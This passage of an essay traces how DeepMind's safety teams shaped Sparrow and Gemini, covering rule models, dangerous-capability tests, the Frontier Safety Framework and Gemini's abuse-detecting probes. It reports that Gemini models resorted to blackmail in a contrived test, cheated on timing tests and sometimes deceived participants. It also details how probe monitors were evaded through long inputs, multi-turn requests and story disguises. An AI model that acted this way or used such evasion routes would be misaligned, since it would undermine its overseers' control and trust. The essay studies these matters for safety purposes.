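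DeepMind followed Gopher with Chinchilla, a model a quarter of its size. The research behind Chinchilla showed that developers could train more capable large models with the same computing power. Hassabis told TIME in January 2023 that the company's internal ethics board had discussed whether publishing the research would be unethical, since less careful companies could use it. DeepMind published it in early 2022, partly because, in Hassabis's words, "we weren't the only people to know".

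That board, the Institutional Review Committee, had members from all parts of the company and met under Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer. When members disagreed, DeepMind's executives decided. In the Chinchilla case, the company had a forum for raising an objection about accelerating AI, but the objection did not prevail. Hassabis did not say what the safety teams had advised.

### How Sparrow learned rules

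Sparrow, the Scalable Alignment Team's most ambitious project of 2022, started from Chinchilla. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, the paper on Sparrow, describes two additions to the usual method of learning from human feedback, both meant to make the judges' task easier.

Sparrow had 23 written rules, which barred it from making threats or hateful comments and from pretending to be human, among other things. When a person only says which of two answers is better, a developer can't tell whether the worse one was rude, dangerous or just dull. The researchers therefore asked people about each rule separately. Participants tried to trick Sparrow into breaking a rule in conversation, and the researchers used their judgements to train a rule model, which estimated whether a conversation broke a given rule. Collecting judgements about single rules also made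 this training more efficient.

Sparrow could also search the internet with Google and show a passage in support of its answer. Most people can't say offhand whether a claim about the International Space Station is true, but they can judge whether a quotation supports it. Irving's team had already worked on models that support their answers with quotations, and Sparrow applied the idea to dialogue.

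Participants also chose their favorite of several answers to the same question, some with evidence and some without. A preference model learned from these choices, as the reward predictor had in 2017, and learned when an answer needed a source. Reinforcement learning then trained Sparrow to score well with both the preference model and the rule model, and the process repeated.

When participants asked factual questions, they found Sparrow's answer plausible and supported by its evidence 78 percent of the time. Their attempts to make it break a rule succeeded 8 percent of the time. The original chatbot, which had only a written description of good behaviour to guide it, broke the rules roughly three times as often, according to DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022). People also preferred Sparrow's answers more often than those of the simpler versions.

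These were real improvements, but the numbers are easy to overrate. More than one in five factual answers were not both plausible and supported by their source, and even an answer that met both conditions could be false if the source was wrong. The 8 percent figure depends on how skilful the participants were and which rules the researchers had written. A public chatbot would have faced millions of people, some of them very persistent.

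The training also made some social biases worse. These biases were distributional, meaning they show up across many answers. A chatbot that assumes a nurse is a woman in one conversation breaks no obvious rule, but it is biased if it nearly always does so. A judge who sees one conversation at a time is unlikely to notice, so the rules did not help much with this kind of bias.

DeepMind had also not settled who should write the rules. Its researchers did not consider the 23 they had written ready for real-world use. The company wanted advice from policy makers, social scientists, ethicists, users and the groups that a chatbot might harm. In VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot*, Eugenio Zuccarelli, a data scientist at CVS Health, doubted that a fixed list could keep up with changing norms or cover every sensitive case. Irving expected a future system to need many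 more rules, with a few general ones at the top and a lot of detail about particular cases below.

### Why Sparrow did not become a product

DeepMind announced Sparrow on 22 September 2022 as a "research model and proof of concept". Irving told VentureBeat that DeepMind had not deployed it because the model had many biases and other flaws. Asked about business uses, he said, "We're not close to there." About ten weeks later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had also trained with human feedback.

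The faults that a safety researcher found in the system may have had little effect on DeepMind's decision to keep it from the public. The researchers had picked dialogue partly to develop better ways of supervising AI, so they could succeed without releasing anything. DeepMind also did not usually launch consumer products. According to The Decoder's *Google may use DeepMind's Sparrow as ChatGPT competitor*, it had mostly worked as a research institute whose technology Google built into products. Stronger evidence of the safety team's influence would be a planned launch that Irving's objections stopped, but neither he nor Hassabis described one.

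TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on The Infinity Machine* (2026), a summary of an interview with Hassabis's biographer, reports that Google had working chatbots in 2022 but held them back because it feared that invented facts would damage its reputation for reliable information. Hassabis later admitted to Mallaby that the public was much more tolerant of such errors than Google had assumed. If that account is right, Google's concern for its reputation would probably have kept a DeepMind chatbot off the market too, whatever the safety team thought.

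DeepMind's position changed quickly once ChatGPT was popular. In January 2023 Hassabis told TIME that the company was considering a "private beta" of Sparrow, a test with selected users, later that year. TIME reported that DeepMind was taking its time to work on features ChatGPT lacked, such as citing sources. This explanation is slightly odd because Sparrow already cited sources in September 2022, though Hassabis may have wanted it to do so more reliably. In early March a wider release was still possible, according to Axios' *AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky* (2023). DeepMind never opened Sparrow to the public.

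The competition had changed between September and January, but nobody at DeepMind had announced a solution to Sparrow's biases. Mallaby, quoted in the LessWrong *Book review*, judges that once consumers had embraced ChatGPT, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled". The same pressure that made a company less cautious could also have led it to use a safety team's work in a product, since Sparrow was the most obvious chatbot DeepMind had.

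Sparrow shows that working closely with a model's builders gives safety researchers little influence over products if the builders have none themselves. Irving's team had one of DeepMind's best language models, good relations with the people who trained it, and a working chatbot. In 2022 the team still could not release it to the public, because the people who could launch a product worked elsewhere in Google. OpenAI was already selling access to its language models, and it used its safety researchers' methods in InstructGPT, a model for paying customers, before ChatGPT existed.

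### Different preparation for building models

The teams gave their members very different experience. The Scalable Alignment Team wanted software engineers who had worked with high-performance computing and large shared codebases, and valued a background in language processing. It also hired cognitive scientists to design experiments on human judges. Many of the Alignment Team's projects used smaller models that posed less of an engineering challenge, although a few used DeepMind's largest ones.

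People who had worked on Sparrow knew how to collect human judgements, train reward models and apply reinforcement learning to a large language model. These are the main skills of post-training, and they soon became much more valuable. Shah said in 2023 that DeepMind already had the capabilities to build many useful products, and that the bottleneck was now making models do good things and avoid bad ones. Members of Shah's team who worked on threat models or the theory of agents got little practice in post-training.

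If distance from model building prevents drift, former members of Irving's team should have moved into leading model development more often than former members of Shah's. Comparing the two teams is better than comparing companies, because both teams had the same employer and much the same purpose. The comparison is still rough, because the teams had about two dozen people in total, so one person's career could change the result, and because researchers who enjoyed working on large models had good reason to choose Irving's team.

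## 2023 and 2024: the merger, Gemini and a new safety organisation

In 2022 DeepMind's safety researchers had a working chatbot, but the people who could launch one worked elsewhere in Google. Two reorganisations removed that obstacle. Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain in April 2023 and assigned the new unit to build Gemini. In October 2024 it moved the Gemini app team into the unit. Google's *The AI opportunity* cites better feedback and quicker deployment as the reasons.

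### A merger to catch up

In *Google DeepMind*, their announcement of 20 April 2023, Pichai and Hassabis promised faster progress and said the new unit would help Google build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly". Hassabis told staff in *Announcing Google DeepMind* (2023) that they needed to work faster, collaborate more closely and simplify how they made decisions. Neither executive explained how merging the laboratories would make AI safer.

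Competition explains the merger better. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described it as Google's latest attempt not to fall behind. Google employees had told Bloomberg that the company was compromising on misinformation and other harms to compete with ChatGPT. The Decoder's *With Google Deepmind, Pichai is putting all his chips on one card* cites a report from March 2023, before the merger, that the two laboratories were working together on a secret project called Gemini.

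Hassabis became chief executive of the new unit. Koray Kavukcuoglu ran research and led a new Scientific Board, whose members Legg helped choose. Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI research, became chief scientist and reported directly to Pichai. Pichai asked him to lead the company's most important technical AI projects, starting with the series of models that became Gemini. Two people familiar with the change told Alba and Love that Dean would no longer manage large teams. Dean left in August 2026 to start a company, according to Axios.

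DeepMind's AGI safety teams joined the new unit with the rest of their laboratory, but Pichai kept Google's research on responsible AI in Google Research, under James Manyika. The researchers studying risks from future AI were therefore in the unit that built Gemini, while many of those studying the harms of existing AI were not. The main reason was probably where each group already worked, more than any view about how close safety researchers should be to model development.

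### Gemini's leaders

Google published a technical report, *Gemini*, with the first models in December 2023. It lists Dean and Oriol Vinyals, who was known for DeepMind's StarCraft program, as the overall technical leads. It names Rohan Anil, Sebastian Borgeaud and Yonghui Wu as the leads for text, and Jean-Baptiste Alayrac, Jiahui Yu and Radu Soricut as the leads for images. The leads had become known for building models. Borgeaud, for example, had worked on Gopher, and Alayrac on Flamingo, a model that handles both images and text.

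Amelia Glaese came closest to being a safety researcher who became a Gemini lead. Glaese was first author on the Sparrow paper and then led Gemini's work on human data, the examples and judgements from people that post-training depends on. Sparrow was excellent preparation for that job, so the case fits the argument that safety researchers who work on products learn the skills to run them. But Glaese had also worked on Gopher before Sparrow, and may never have been mainly a safety researcher. The Gemini job also covered only one part of training, while others directed the model as a whole.

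### What safety research contributed to the first Gemini

Gemini's developers started their safety training by collecting questions that might draw out a harmful answer. Policy experts and engineers wrote some, and language models generated others. The developers used Gemini's responses to identify its weak areas, then trained it on examples of better answers. To produce enough examples, they gave a language model versions of Google's content policies and had it revise answers and choose between alternatives. In Gemini Pro, the middle-sized model, this training fixed most of the harmful text responses they had found, with no noticeable loss of helpfulness.

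The technique was "loosely inspired" by Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic had published. Although DeepMind's own safety teams had spent years on related problems, Gemini's developers took their main idea for this part of the training from a competitor. They did not necessarily ignore their colleagues, since Anthropic's method suited the task. Their choice shows that a flagship model's developers can adopt a safety technique from a published paper, even if its inventors work elsewhere.

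Ideas from DeepMind's safety teams also appear in Gemini. The developers trained it to give detailed citations, much as Irving's team had trained a model to support its answers with quotations. They also tested Gemini for bias with the same setup that the Sparrow researchers had used. Work on factual accuracy as a whole cut the share of inaccurate answers on one set of questions from 7.9 to 3.4 percent. On another set, of questions with no good answer, Gemini Pro had never admitted that it could not answer, and after this work it did so about 69 percent of the time. These gains were useful, but the developers could have taken the same ideas from the safety teams' papers if those teams had worked at another company.

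The AGI safety team's most direct contribution was testing. Shah and colleagues list Gemini 1.0 among the models the team tested for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could help cause large-scale harm. A longer version of the technical report, *Gemini* (2023), gives the results. The strongest models solved simple hacking challenges but struggled with those that required a lot of exploration and planning. Gemini sometimes deceived or influenced human participants in conversation, though the overall results were mixed. As an autonomous agent, it was not close to completing most of the tasks involved in acquiring resources and improving itself. Experts also graded its answers to 50 hostile questions each on biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and the testers concluded that it was unlikely to provide information that would lead to a catastrophe.

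For what Google called assurance evaluations, which included tests for dangerous capabilities, the testers worked outside the model development team and kept their questions secret from it. Developers who know the questions can train a model to do well on them, deliberately or not, without making it any safer. The testers also gave the developers only high-level findings. This secrecy made the results more trustworthy but limited how much they could help the developers improve the model. Specialist red teams gave more detailed feedback. They found that simple tricks could make early versions of Gemini promote violence or self-harm, and the developers reduced the problem in later versions.

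### One head for two kinds of safety work

In February 2024 Google DeepMind announced an organisation called AI Safety and Alignment, which combined existing safety teams with new researchers and engineers. Gemini was then attracting criticism because users could get it to write deceptive material about the coming US presidential election. Google chose Anca Dragan to lead the organisation. She was a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who studied how robots can infer what people want, and had worked on safety at Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars. She split her time between the new job and running a laboratory at Berkeley.

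Dragan thought that work on present harms and work on catastrophic risks often used the same techniques, and that each could help the other. The structure of the organisation reflected this. Shah and colleagues describe three groups in it:

- The AGI Safety and Alignment Team had two parts. One did research on alignment, and the other, called Frontier Safety, tested models for dangerous capabilities.
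- Gemini Safety, which trained the current models, gave early priority to bad medical advice, child safety and bias.
- Voices of All in Alignment studied how to align a model with people who hold different values and opinions.

Dragan, Shah, Dafoe and Dave Orr led the AGI safety team. Legg was its executive sponsor, a senior figure who supports a team without running it day to day.

The AGI safety team chose this division of labour deliberately. When a reader asked online in 2024 why the team did not concentrate on making current models safe, one of its leaders replied that most of that work had little relevance to the problems of AGI safety, especially misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals its designers did not intend). The leader guessed that concentrating on it entirely would slow the team's research by roughly a factor of ten, but also gave two reasons for doing some practical work.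 It reveals problems that nobody would otherwise think of, and it gives the team experience it would need when it eventually put its research into practice.

The division between the teams was not strict. Members of the AGI safety team worked on activation steering, a way of changing a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity, which could be tried on current systems. An intern at Gemini Safety was the first author of an outside paper on why safety training is often shallow. Sebastian Farquhar had led a project to detect invented answers by asking a model the same question several times and checking whether the replies agree in meaning. Other Google teams had taken up this work by 2024, though it's unclear whether any of it had been used in Gemini.

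The most important effect of putting both groups under one head was to make it easier for safety research to reach the model. DeepMind's safety teams had previously needed to persuade colleagues in other parts of the company. From 2024, Dragan headed the AGI safety team's organisation and was also responsible for Gemini's safety training, so she could ask her own staff to try any of the team's ideas she liked. She could also take both groups' concerns to executives who needed her to get Gemini ready for release.

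The arrangement posed a risk to long-term research, because someone responsible for this month's Gemini release has good reasons to borrow researchers from a team whose work may not be useful for years. There is little sign that this happened in 2024. The AGI safety team kept its own research programme, grew quickly and had Legg as a second senior supporter. Having a common head reduced the separation in management, but most people's work changed little.

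### The size of the AGI safety team

The AGI safety team grew by 39 percent in 2023 and by another 37 percent by August 2024, for a total of about 90 percent. Shah said the growth figures used one specific but arbitrary definition of the team, though he expected other definitions to give similar results. He put the team's size in 2024 at between 30 and 50 people, depending on whom one counted. That range left out people working on present-day safety and on making models resistant to attack.

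A team that had grown by 90 percent to reach 30 to 50 people would have had about 16 to 26 members at the end of 2022. Krakovna's figure for the two earlier safety teams, about 20 to 25, falls within that range. The comparison is rough because the later team also included Frontier Safety, and some of the growth may have come from moving existing staff. But Google was clearly putting more people into research on severe risks while it hurried to catch up with OpenAI.

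Irving, an experienced leader, left during this growth for the British government's AI Safety Institute (UKTN, 2024). His work on Gopher and Sparrow had made him an obvious candidate to help lead Gemini.

### Google moves its responsibility teams

Google also reorganised the staff outside the AGI safety team who worked on the ethics and social effects of its existing products. The best-known group was Responsible Innovation, whose roughly 30 members checked projects across the company against Google's AI Principles, a public list of aims and prohibited uses. It belonged to the compliance office and carried out more than 500 reviews in 2023.

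In early 2024 the group's founder, Jen Gennai, left suddenly, and Google split the group. About 90 percent of its members went to Trust and Safety, the division that deals with abuse of Google's services, according to BTW Media. A Google spokesperson said the change would strengthen the work and extend it across the company, but would not say how the reviews would operate, and employees did not know either. OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reports that some of them doubted whether Google could keep its promise to develop AI responsibly. A larger division may well have had more power to enforce a decision, but the reviewers no longer belonged to a small group whose main purpose was to question projects.

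A second move followed in April, when Pichai told staff in *Building for our AI future* that Responsible AI teams in Google Research would join Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Other responsibility teams had recently gone to Trust and Safety, where Google was investing more in testing. Pichai expected these changes to clarify who was responsible for what and to improve communication between people working on models, products and users' complaints.

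Pichai's reasoning supports part of the case against separation. A year earlier he had left the responsibility teams outside Google DeepMind, but he now thought they could do more if they were closer to the models. However, he was also moving nearly everyone who built large models into Google DeepMind, mainly to simplify decisions and work faster, so the responsibility teams may have moved only because the work they studied did. In September 2026, Google did the opposite and moved its AI responsibility team out of Google DeepMind.

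### The review councils

Google DeepMind had a formal procedure for deciding whether a model was acceptable. Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), which the company wrote at the British government's request, explains how it worked:

1. Staff from a group called Responsible Development and Innovation asked whether a proposed model might pose ethical or safety risks.
2. If it might, they worked with its developers on a written assessment of the risks, the benefits and the planned safeguards, and updated this as the model developed.
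3. Google DeepMind tested its leading models, with the choice of tests depending on the kind of model.
4. The Responsibility and Safety Council read the assessment and the test results, and recommended whether the project should continue and on what conditions.

Senior leaders from different parts of Google DeepMind served on the council in rotation. It had been meeting for more than five years by October 2023, so it was probably DeepMind's old Institutional Review Committee under a new name. During the Gemini project it set targets that the model had to meet in tests on subjects such as child safety. A council has more influence when it sets targets before the tests than when it comments on a finished model, because the developers know what they have to achieve. But Google did not publish the targets or say what would have happened if Gemini had missed one.

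Legg led a second body, the AGI Safety Council, which dealt with extreme risks from very capable systems and recommended safety measures. This small group of senior people was distinct from the AGI safety team, which did the research. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) later gave the council a role in reviewing the company's response to dangerous capabilities. Above both bodies, Google had a Responsible AI Council of senior executives for new and high-risk questions from anywhere in the company.

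These councils gave safety staff a regular opportunity to raise objections, which matters in a company with many competing projects. But they did not make the AGI safety team independent of the people it advised, because the members of the Responsibility and Safety Council were Google DeepMind leaders whose other work could depend on Gemini's success.

### The first Frontier Safety Framework

In May 2024 Google DeepMind published the Frontier Safety Framework, a procedure for dealing with dangerous capabilities before they appeared. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) said that the risks the framework covered were beyond the capabilities of existing models and that the company hoped to implement it fully by early 2025. The Frontier Safety group had coordinated the work.

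The framework's central idea is the critical capability level, a threshold at which a model could pose a severe risk unless the company added safeguards. To set one, researchers considered the main ways a model could cause harm in a particular field and worked out the least it would have to be able to do. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) contains seven of these thresholds:

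| Field | What a model at the threshold could do |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented computers |
| Biology, amateurs | Significantly help a non-expert to develop a known biological threat |
| Biology, experts | Significantly help an expert to develop a new threat that could cause a severe incident |
| Hacking, automation | Fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly protected organisations |
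| Hacking, assistance | Enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks |
| AI research, acceleration | Greatly speed up research at a leading laboratory, for example by tripling the pace of improvement in algorithms |
| AI research, automation | Fully automate AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labour |

Google DeepMind planned to test its models well before they reached a threshold. It aimed to repeat the tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, and after every three months of fine-tuning. Each test had an alarm point. A model that reached it might cross the threshold before the next round of testing, so the company would write a plan for responding.

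The plan would draw on two kinds of safeguard. Security measures make it harder to steal the model's weights, since a thief could remove any protection added in training. These measures had five levels, from ordinary industry practice to a system in which people generally could not access the weights at all. Deployment measures control what users can do with the model, and they had four levels. At the lowest, the company would use normal safety training and filters. At the third, it would release a model only after a red team had confirmed that the safeguards met a target set in advance. The highest required great confidence that nobody could use the dangerous ability, and Google DeepMind admitted that researchers did not yet know how to achieve this.

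The first version of the Frontier Safety Framework dealt mainly with people misusing a model and left the danger of a misaligned model acting against people to future work. This was a large gap, since that danger was one of the main reasons for having an AGI safety team. Misuse probably came first because it is easier to test whether a model can help with a cyberattack than whether it would secretly work against its developers. The 2025 version added a section on models that deceive the people overseeing them.

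Google DeepMind also did not say which safeguards each threshold required, and Shah and colleagues were still working on this months later. They agreed with critics that the framework "doesn't include commitments", explaining that the science was young and good practice would have to change. They cared about whether the work got done, and noted that the team had tested Gemini 1.5 and reported the results. They believed those tests were enough to rule out extreme risk with high confidence.

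This defence is fair about the testing. A company can break a promise, and Google DeepMind ran tests it had not promised. But the results were no reason to delay Gemini 1.5, so the company gave up little by following its framework. A commitment matters most when a model passes an alarm point and a competitor has just released something better, which had not yet happened. Outside critics wanted firmer promises for that situation, as suggested by the title of one response, *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*.

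The framework is still some of the best evidence from these years that the AGI safety team had influence. Shah and colleagues wrote that a small team had led the strategy on this subject for all of Google, which uses advanced models in many products. Outside pressure made some policy likely, since Anthropic and OpenAI already had similar policies and the British government had asked Google DeepMind in September 2023 how it would handle more dangerous models. But the company needed people who could design the tests, and the AGI safety team had them.

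### Who could stop a launch

Under the framework, if a model passed its alarm point before the right safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind would "put on hold" further development or release, or take other steps such as running more precise tests. The second option let managers continue while they found out more, which could be sensible or could become an excuse not to pause. The framework did not name anyone who would choose between the two.

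An earlier plan had been more specific about who would decide. In its answer to the British government, Google DeepMind said it was considering giving each advanced model a risk category before training. The category would determine the safeguards, and developers could relax them only with the approval of a committee of experts. The company left the committee out of the framework it published seven months later.

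In practice, executives decided whether to stop a launch. The Responsibility and Safety Council, the AGI safety team and Dragan could advise against one but not block it. Hassabis ran the unit that built Gemini, and Pichai could overrule him. Both had publicly promised to speed up Google's progress in AI, so anyone who objected to a launch on safety grounds had to persuade executives who had a lot to lose from a delay.

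## 2025 and 2026: the AGI safety team begins to work on Gemini itself

At the end of 2024, the AGI safety team tested Gemini and advised the executives who launched it, while other people decided how to train it. Over the next year and a half, the team became much more directly involved with the model. In July 2026, Shah and Farquhar wrote that AI development was now in its "midgame" and that the team was concentrating more on getting its work into production, the systems that Google's customers and staff use.

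### Research with a use in mind

The shift began well before July 2026. In early 2025 members of the team still chose most of their own projects, but Shah no longer thought they should work on whatever seemed most important. In a Google DeepMind hiring notice published that February, he favoured research that needed a large company's models and computing power, or that the company would clearly want to adopt at some point. Researchers did not have to make it usable straight away, but they had to keep its eventual use in mind.

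Shah listed six things he hoped the team would do by the end of 2025, and guessed that it would manage four or five. Most were research or preparation, such as showing that some form of debate works on a realistic task. One was to prepare safety measures based on a model's internal activity for deployment, if they could beat ordinary measures on at least speed or cost. Google DeepMind also advertised jobs in a new subteam, Applied Interpretability, which would use such methods to make models safer in production.

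The team's other interpretability research became more practical too. It had centred on sparse autoencoders, a method for breaking a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts. When the researchers tried the method on useful tasks, the results were mostly negative, and they moved most of their effort elsewhere. They now start from a safety problem and measure their progress on it.

### Why the team changed course

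The team had avoided working on Gemini's immediate priorities because the work took a lot of effort and the priorities seemed like poor analogies for future risks. Shah and Farquhar said the team changed course because today's models resemble the ones that will matter, early choices may affect later models, and there may be little time left.

The argument from resemblance is that current models are probably similar enough to the systems that will greatly speed up AI research that progress on current models will carry over. Yet in a hiring notice the same month, Farquhar and Shah expected much of the work on current systems not to carry over to the ones that pose serious risks. The two statements are compatible if the team can tell which work will carry over. They are also easier to reconcile because the team usually has in mind systems with roughly human intelligence and other advantages,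 such as speed, rather than superintelligence. But the team still has to guess what future systems will be like to choose the right projects, and an earlier guess of that kind had kept it away from Gemini.

Shah had told 80,000 Hours that the good behaviour of current models was little evidence about later ones, because people can still follow what current models do. He worried mainly about models whose arguments people can no longer check. The argument from resemblance is therefore reasonable for Gemini's near successors but much weaker for models far beyond them.

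Early choices could matter because some of a model's useful properties may be easy to lose. Shah and Farquhar's example is the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Models learn to reason from human writing, so people can usually read this text and look for signs of bad intentions. Developers could lose this ability by penalising what a model writes there. In December 2025 Shah expected the chain of thought to remain useful for another four or five years. If its usefulness depends on how developers train models now, a safety team that waits for more dangerous models may act too late to preserve it.

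Finally, a Gemini model of the near future might itself drive the research that produces its successors. The team would then need that particular model to be aligned. Shah did not think this was the most likely outcome. In the same interview, he guessed that AI systems might need about a decade to match human AI researchers, and that they would at first be expensive. He said this before most of the advances of 2026, but even if his guess was right, a modest chance of such a short timeline is enough to justify having some people work on Gemini now.

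This is the strongest of the team's reasons, because it holds even if nothing learned from Gemini applies to superintelligence. But working on Gemini leaves fewer people to work on debate. Farquhar and Shah said they would keep investing in methods for very powerful systems. They consider such methods the only approach that could keep working as AI improves.

These reasons don't reduce the effort that work on Gemini takes, which was the old complaint. The team decided that the effort was worthwhile, and its first studies describe some of the work involved.

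### What Deep Alignment learned about Gemini's training

The new group within the AGI safety team is called Deep Alignment. Its members look for projects that seem likely to matter for future models, then work closely with Gemini teams to get the results into production. Google DeepMind's job advertisement *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* describes the group's aim as making future Geminis more thoroughly aligned by finding and fixing the sources of misalignment.

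To fix a problem in training, researchers need to know which stage causes it. The team's interpretability researchers took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been through pre-training and gave them Gemini's usual supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers, but left out later stages such as reinforcement learning. They then compared the results with the models Google had released.

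The researchers compared how the models responded to ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that looked harmful, and 50,000 anonymous prompts from real users. They also asked each model to make a program run faster and counted how often it cheated on the timing test. On all of these, the partly trained models behaved very much like the finished ones, which the researchers had not expected, according to Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*. They concluded that supervised fine-tuning was a promising place to improve Gemini's behaviour, and planned to work on it.

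The result shows that pre-training and supervised fine-tuning together produce most of the behaviour the researchers measured, but it does not separate their effects. The researchers warned that the result might not hold for other companies' models or for later versions of Gemini. Reinforcement learning could also affect the behaviour indirectly, if the fine-tuning examples come from a model already trained with it.

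Deleting fine-tuning examples that show bad behaviour is an obvious way to use the finding, but it often works surprisingly badly. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* describes an attempt to find out why. The researchers considered seven explanations, including that the filter might miss mild cases of the behaviour, and that a model might infer from the remaining examples what sort of character it is supposed to be and adopt that character's other behaviours.

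They studied three odd behaviors in Gemini. It sometimes did not accept that the year was 2026, sometimes resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test, and expressed distress when someone repeatedly told it that it was wrong.

The researchers took 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, an openly available model that did not show these habits. They prepared one set of answers written by Gemini 3.1 Pro and others written by models from outside Google, then trained a separate copy of Gemini 3 Flash on each set. The copy trained on Gemini's answers was confused about the date and inclined to blackmail, while the other copies largely were not. Since the prompts were identical, the answers must have caused the difference. Distress, by contrast, fell when the researchers switched to Olmo's prompts, whichever model had written the answers.

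They next looked at the 734 prompts for which at least one of the answers mentioned a date:

| Answers to the date prompts | Answers to the other prompts | Confusion about the date |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's training data | Present |
| Olmo's training data | Gemini's | Absent |
| Prompts deleted | Gemini's | Almost unchanged |

Deleting the bad examples barely helped, but replacing them with better ones worked. The same was true of blackmail and the 540 prompts that involved role-play. When the researchers deleted examples, the model seemed to draw on related behaviour in the rest of the data, though they still could not say which examples it used. They described the results as preliminary, and Olmo may have avoided blackmail only because it was not capable enough to come up with it.

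The experiment supports the team's view that early choices can affect later models. When developers train a model on another model's answers, it can pick up a bad habit from that model even after a filter has removed the clearest examples. The researchers pointed out that a good habit can spread the same way. When Farquhar and Shah admitted that the team came late to some opportunities, they gave an example from this area, work on how models select a character from their training data.

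The researchers also tried to teach good traits directly. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic Document Finetuning for Instilling Positive Traits* describes training Gemini 3 Flash on artificial documents about the traits they wanted Gemini to have, and on artificial chats in which it displayed them. Training on the chats worked well, even in situations unlike the training data, such as a long conversation with a user whose delusions kept growing. The documents were harder to use. Early versions of the model could list the right values but did not reliably act on them.

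This study illustrates why changing a model is hard. The researchers wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was vague, but accidentally taught it to ask all the time, even in response to "What is 1+1?" Each training example had looked sensible, but there were too many of them. Some versions also got worse at using software tools, because none of the artificial chats included them. That could look like a principled refusal, since a model that has lost the ability to use a tool may give a false reason for not using it. Mixing in Gemini's ordinary training examples reduced the damage, but after many weeks the researchers still had not gotten the documents to help.

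All of these studies are experiments on copies of Gemini, and none reports a change to a released model. They show that the AGI safety team now has access to Gemini's training and understands it in some detail. The team's work on probes is the best documented example of its research affecting what users receive.

### How probes reached Gemini

Google wants to stop people from using Gemini for cyberattacks. Training the model to refuse is not reliable enough, because determined users find ways around it. Google could have a second language model read every request, but this might double the cost of running Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a much cheaper method.

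As Gemini reads a request, it represents each token as a long list of numbers. A probe is a small program that learns to recognise harmful requests from these numbers. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a weight it has learned, adds up the results for each token, and takes the average over the whole request. If *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the lists for the *n* tokens and *w* is the list of weights, then:

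score = (*w*·*x*₁ + *w*·*x*₂ + … + *w*·*x*ₙ) / *n*

If the score exceeds a threshold, Google can step in before Gemini answers. Gemini already has to calculate the numbers the probe uses, so the probe adds almost no computation.

The simple probe averages over all the tokens in an input, so it fails on long ones. Gemini can read about a million tokens at once, enough for several large programs. If someone puts a 100-token harmful request in front of 900,000 tokens of harmless code, the request makes up about one part in 9,000 of the average. The simple probe missed 99 percent of attacks hidden this way. An attention probe, which learns to give more weight to the tokens that matter, still missed 88 percent.

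Training a probe on long inputs solved the problem but cost 22 times as much, because the data no longer fitted in the memory of Google's chips. The researchers therefore looked for a probe that could learn from short requests and still work on long ones. Using the highest token score instead of the average kept harmless text from diluting the signal, but among 900,000 harmless tokens, one will often score high by chance. One such probe caught every attack in long inputs but also flagged 82 percent of harmless long inputs.

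The probe they selected takes a weighted average over a ten-token window, moves the window along the text one token at a time, and keeps the highest average. This compromise makes a single odd token less likely to trigger the probe, while a short harmful passage can still produce a high score.

| Detector | Attacks missed in long inputs | Harmless long inputs flagged | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
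| Simple averaging probe | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |
| Selected probe | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading each request | 6.06% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The overall error also covers short requests and conversations. It counts a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and Google does not want to block its normal users. The selected probe's overall error was close to that of Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. When the probe decided the clear cases and passed the doubtful 8 percent to Flash, the pair made fewer errors than either did alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

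The probe missed 26 percent of attacks that developed over several turns of a conversation. When the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro disguise harmful requests as part of a story, the probe missed 42 percent and Flash missed 21 percent. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defence. They tested the probes only on what users send to Gemini, not on its answers.

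Even so, their findings informed the probes that Google put into the public versions of Gemini. The paper has seven authors, including Shah and Nanda. They thank a separate group called Gemini Introspection for adding the probes to production, and name 15 people who worked on it. Others at Google supplied data, tests and engineering tools, and cybersecurity experts labelled examples of attacks. Shah and Farquhar call probes a complex change because probes affect many parts of the system that runs Gemini. The AGI safety team could invent a better probe by itself, but would need the agreement and labour of the engineers who run that system to install it.

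The work took less than a year, from Shah publishing the aim in February 2025 to the paper in January 2026. That is quick for a change of this kind, but the conditions were unusually good. Probes don't change the model's weights, need very little compute, and address a danger Google already wanted to reduce, and outside researchers had shown that they were promising. A technique that slowed Gemini down, or protected against a risk that fewer executives believed in, would be a harder test of the team's influence.

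### Why Shah calls the company "apathetic"

In an interview that Wiblin recorded on 4 December 2025, Shah explained that such changes are difficult because Gemini's single set of weights has to meet perhaps a hundred interacting requirements. Google can therefore make only a few safety changes at a time, however many good ideas its researchers have.

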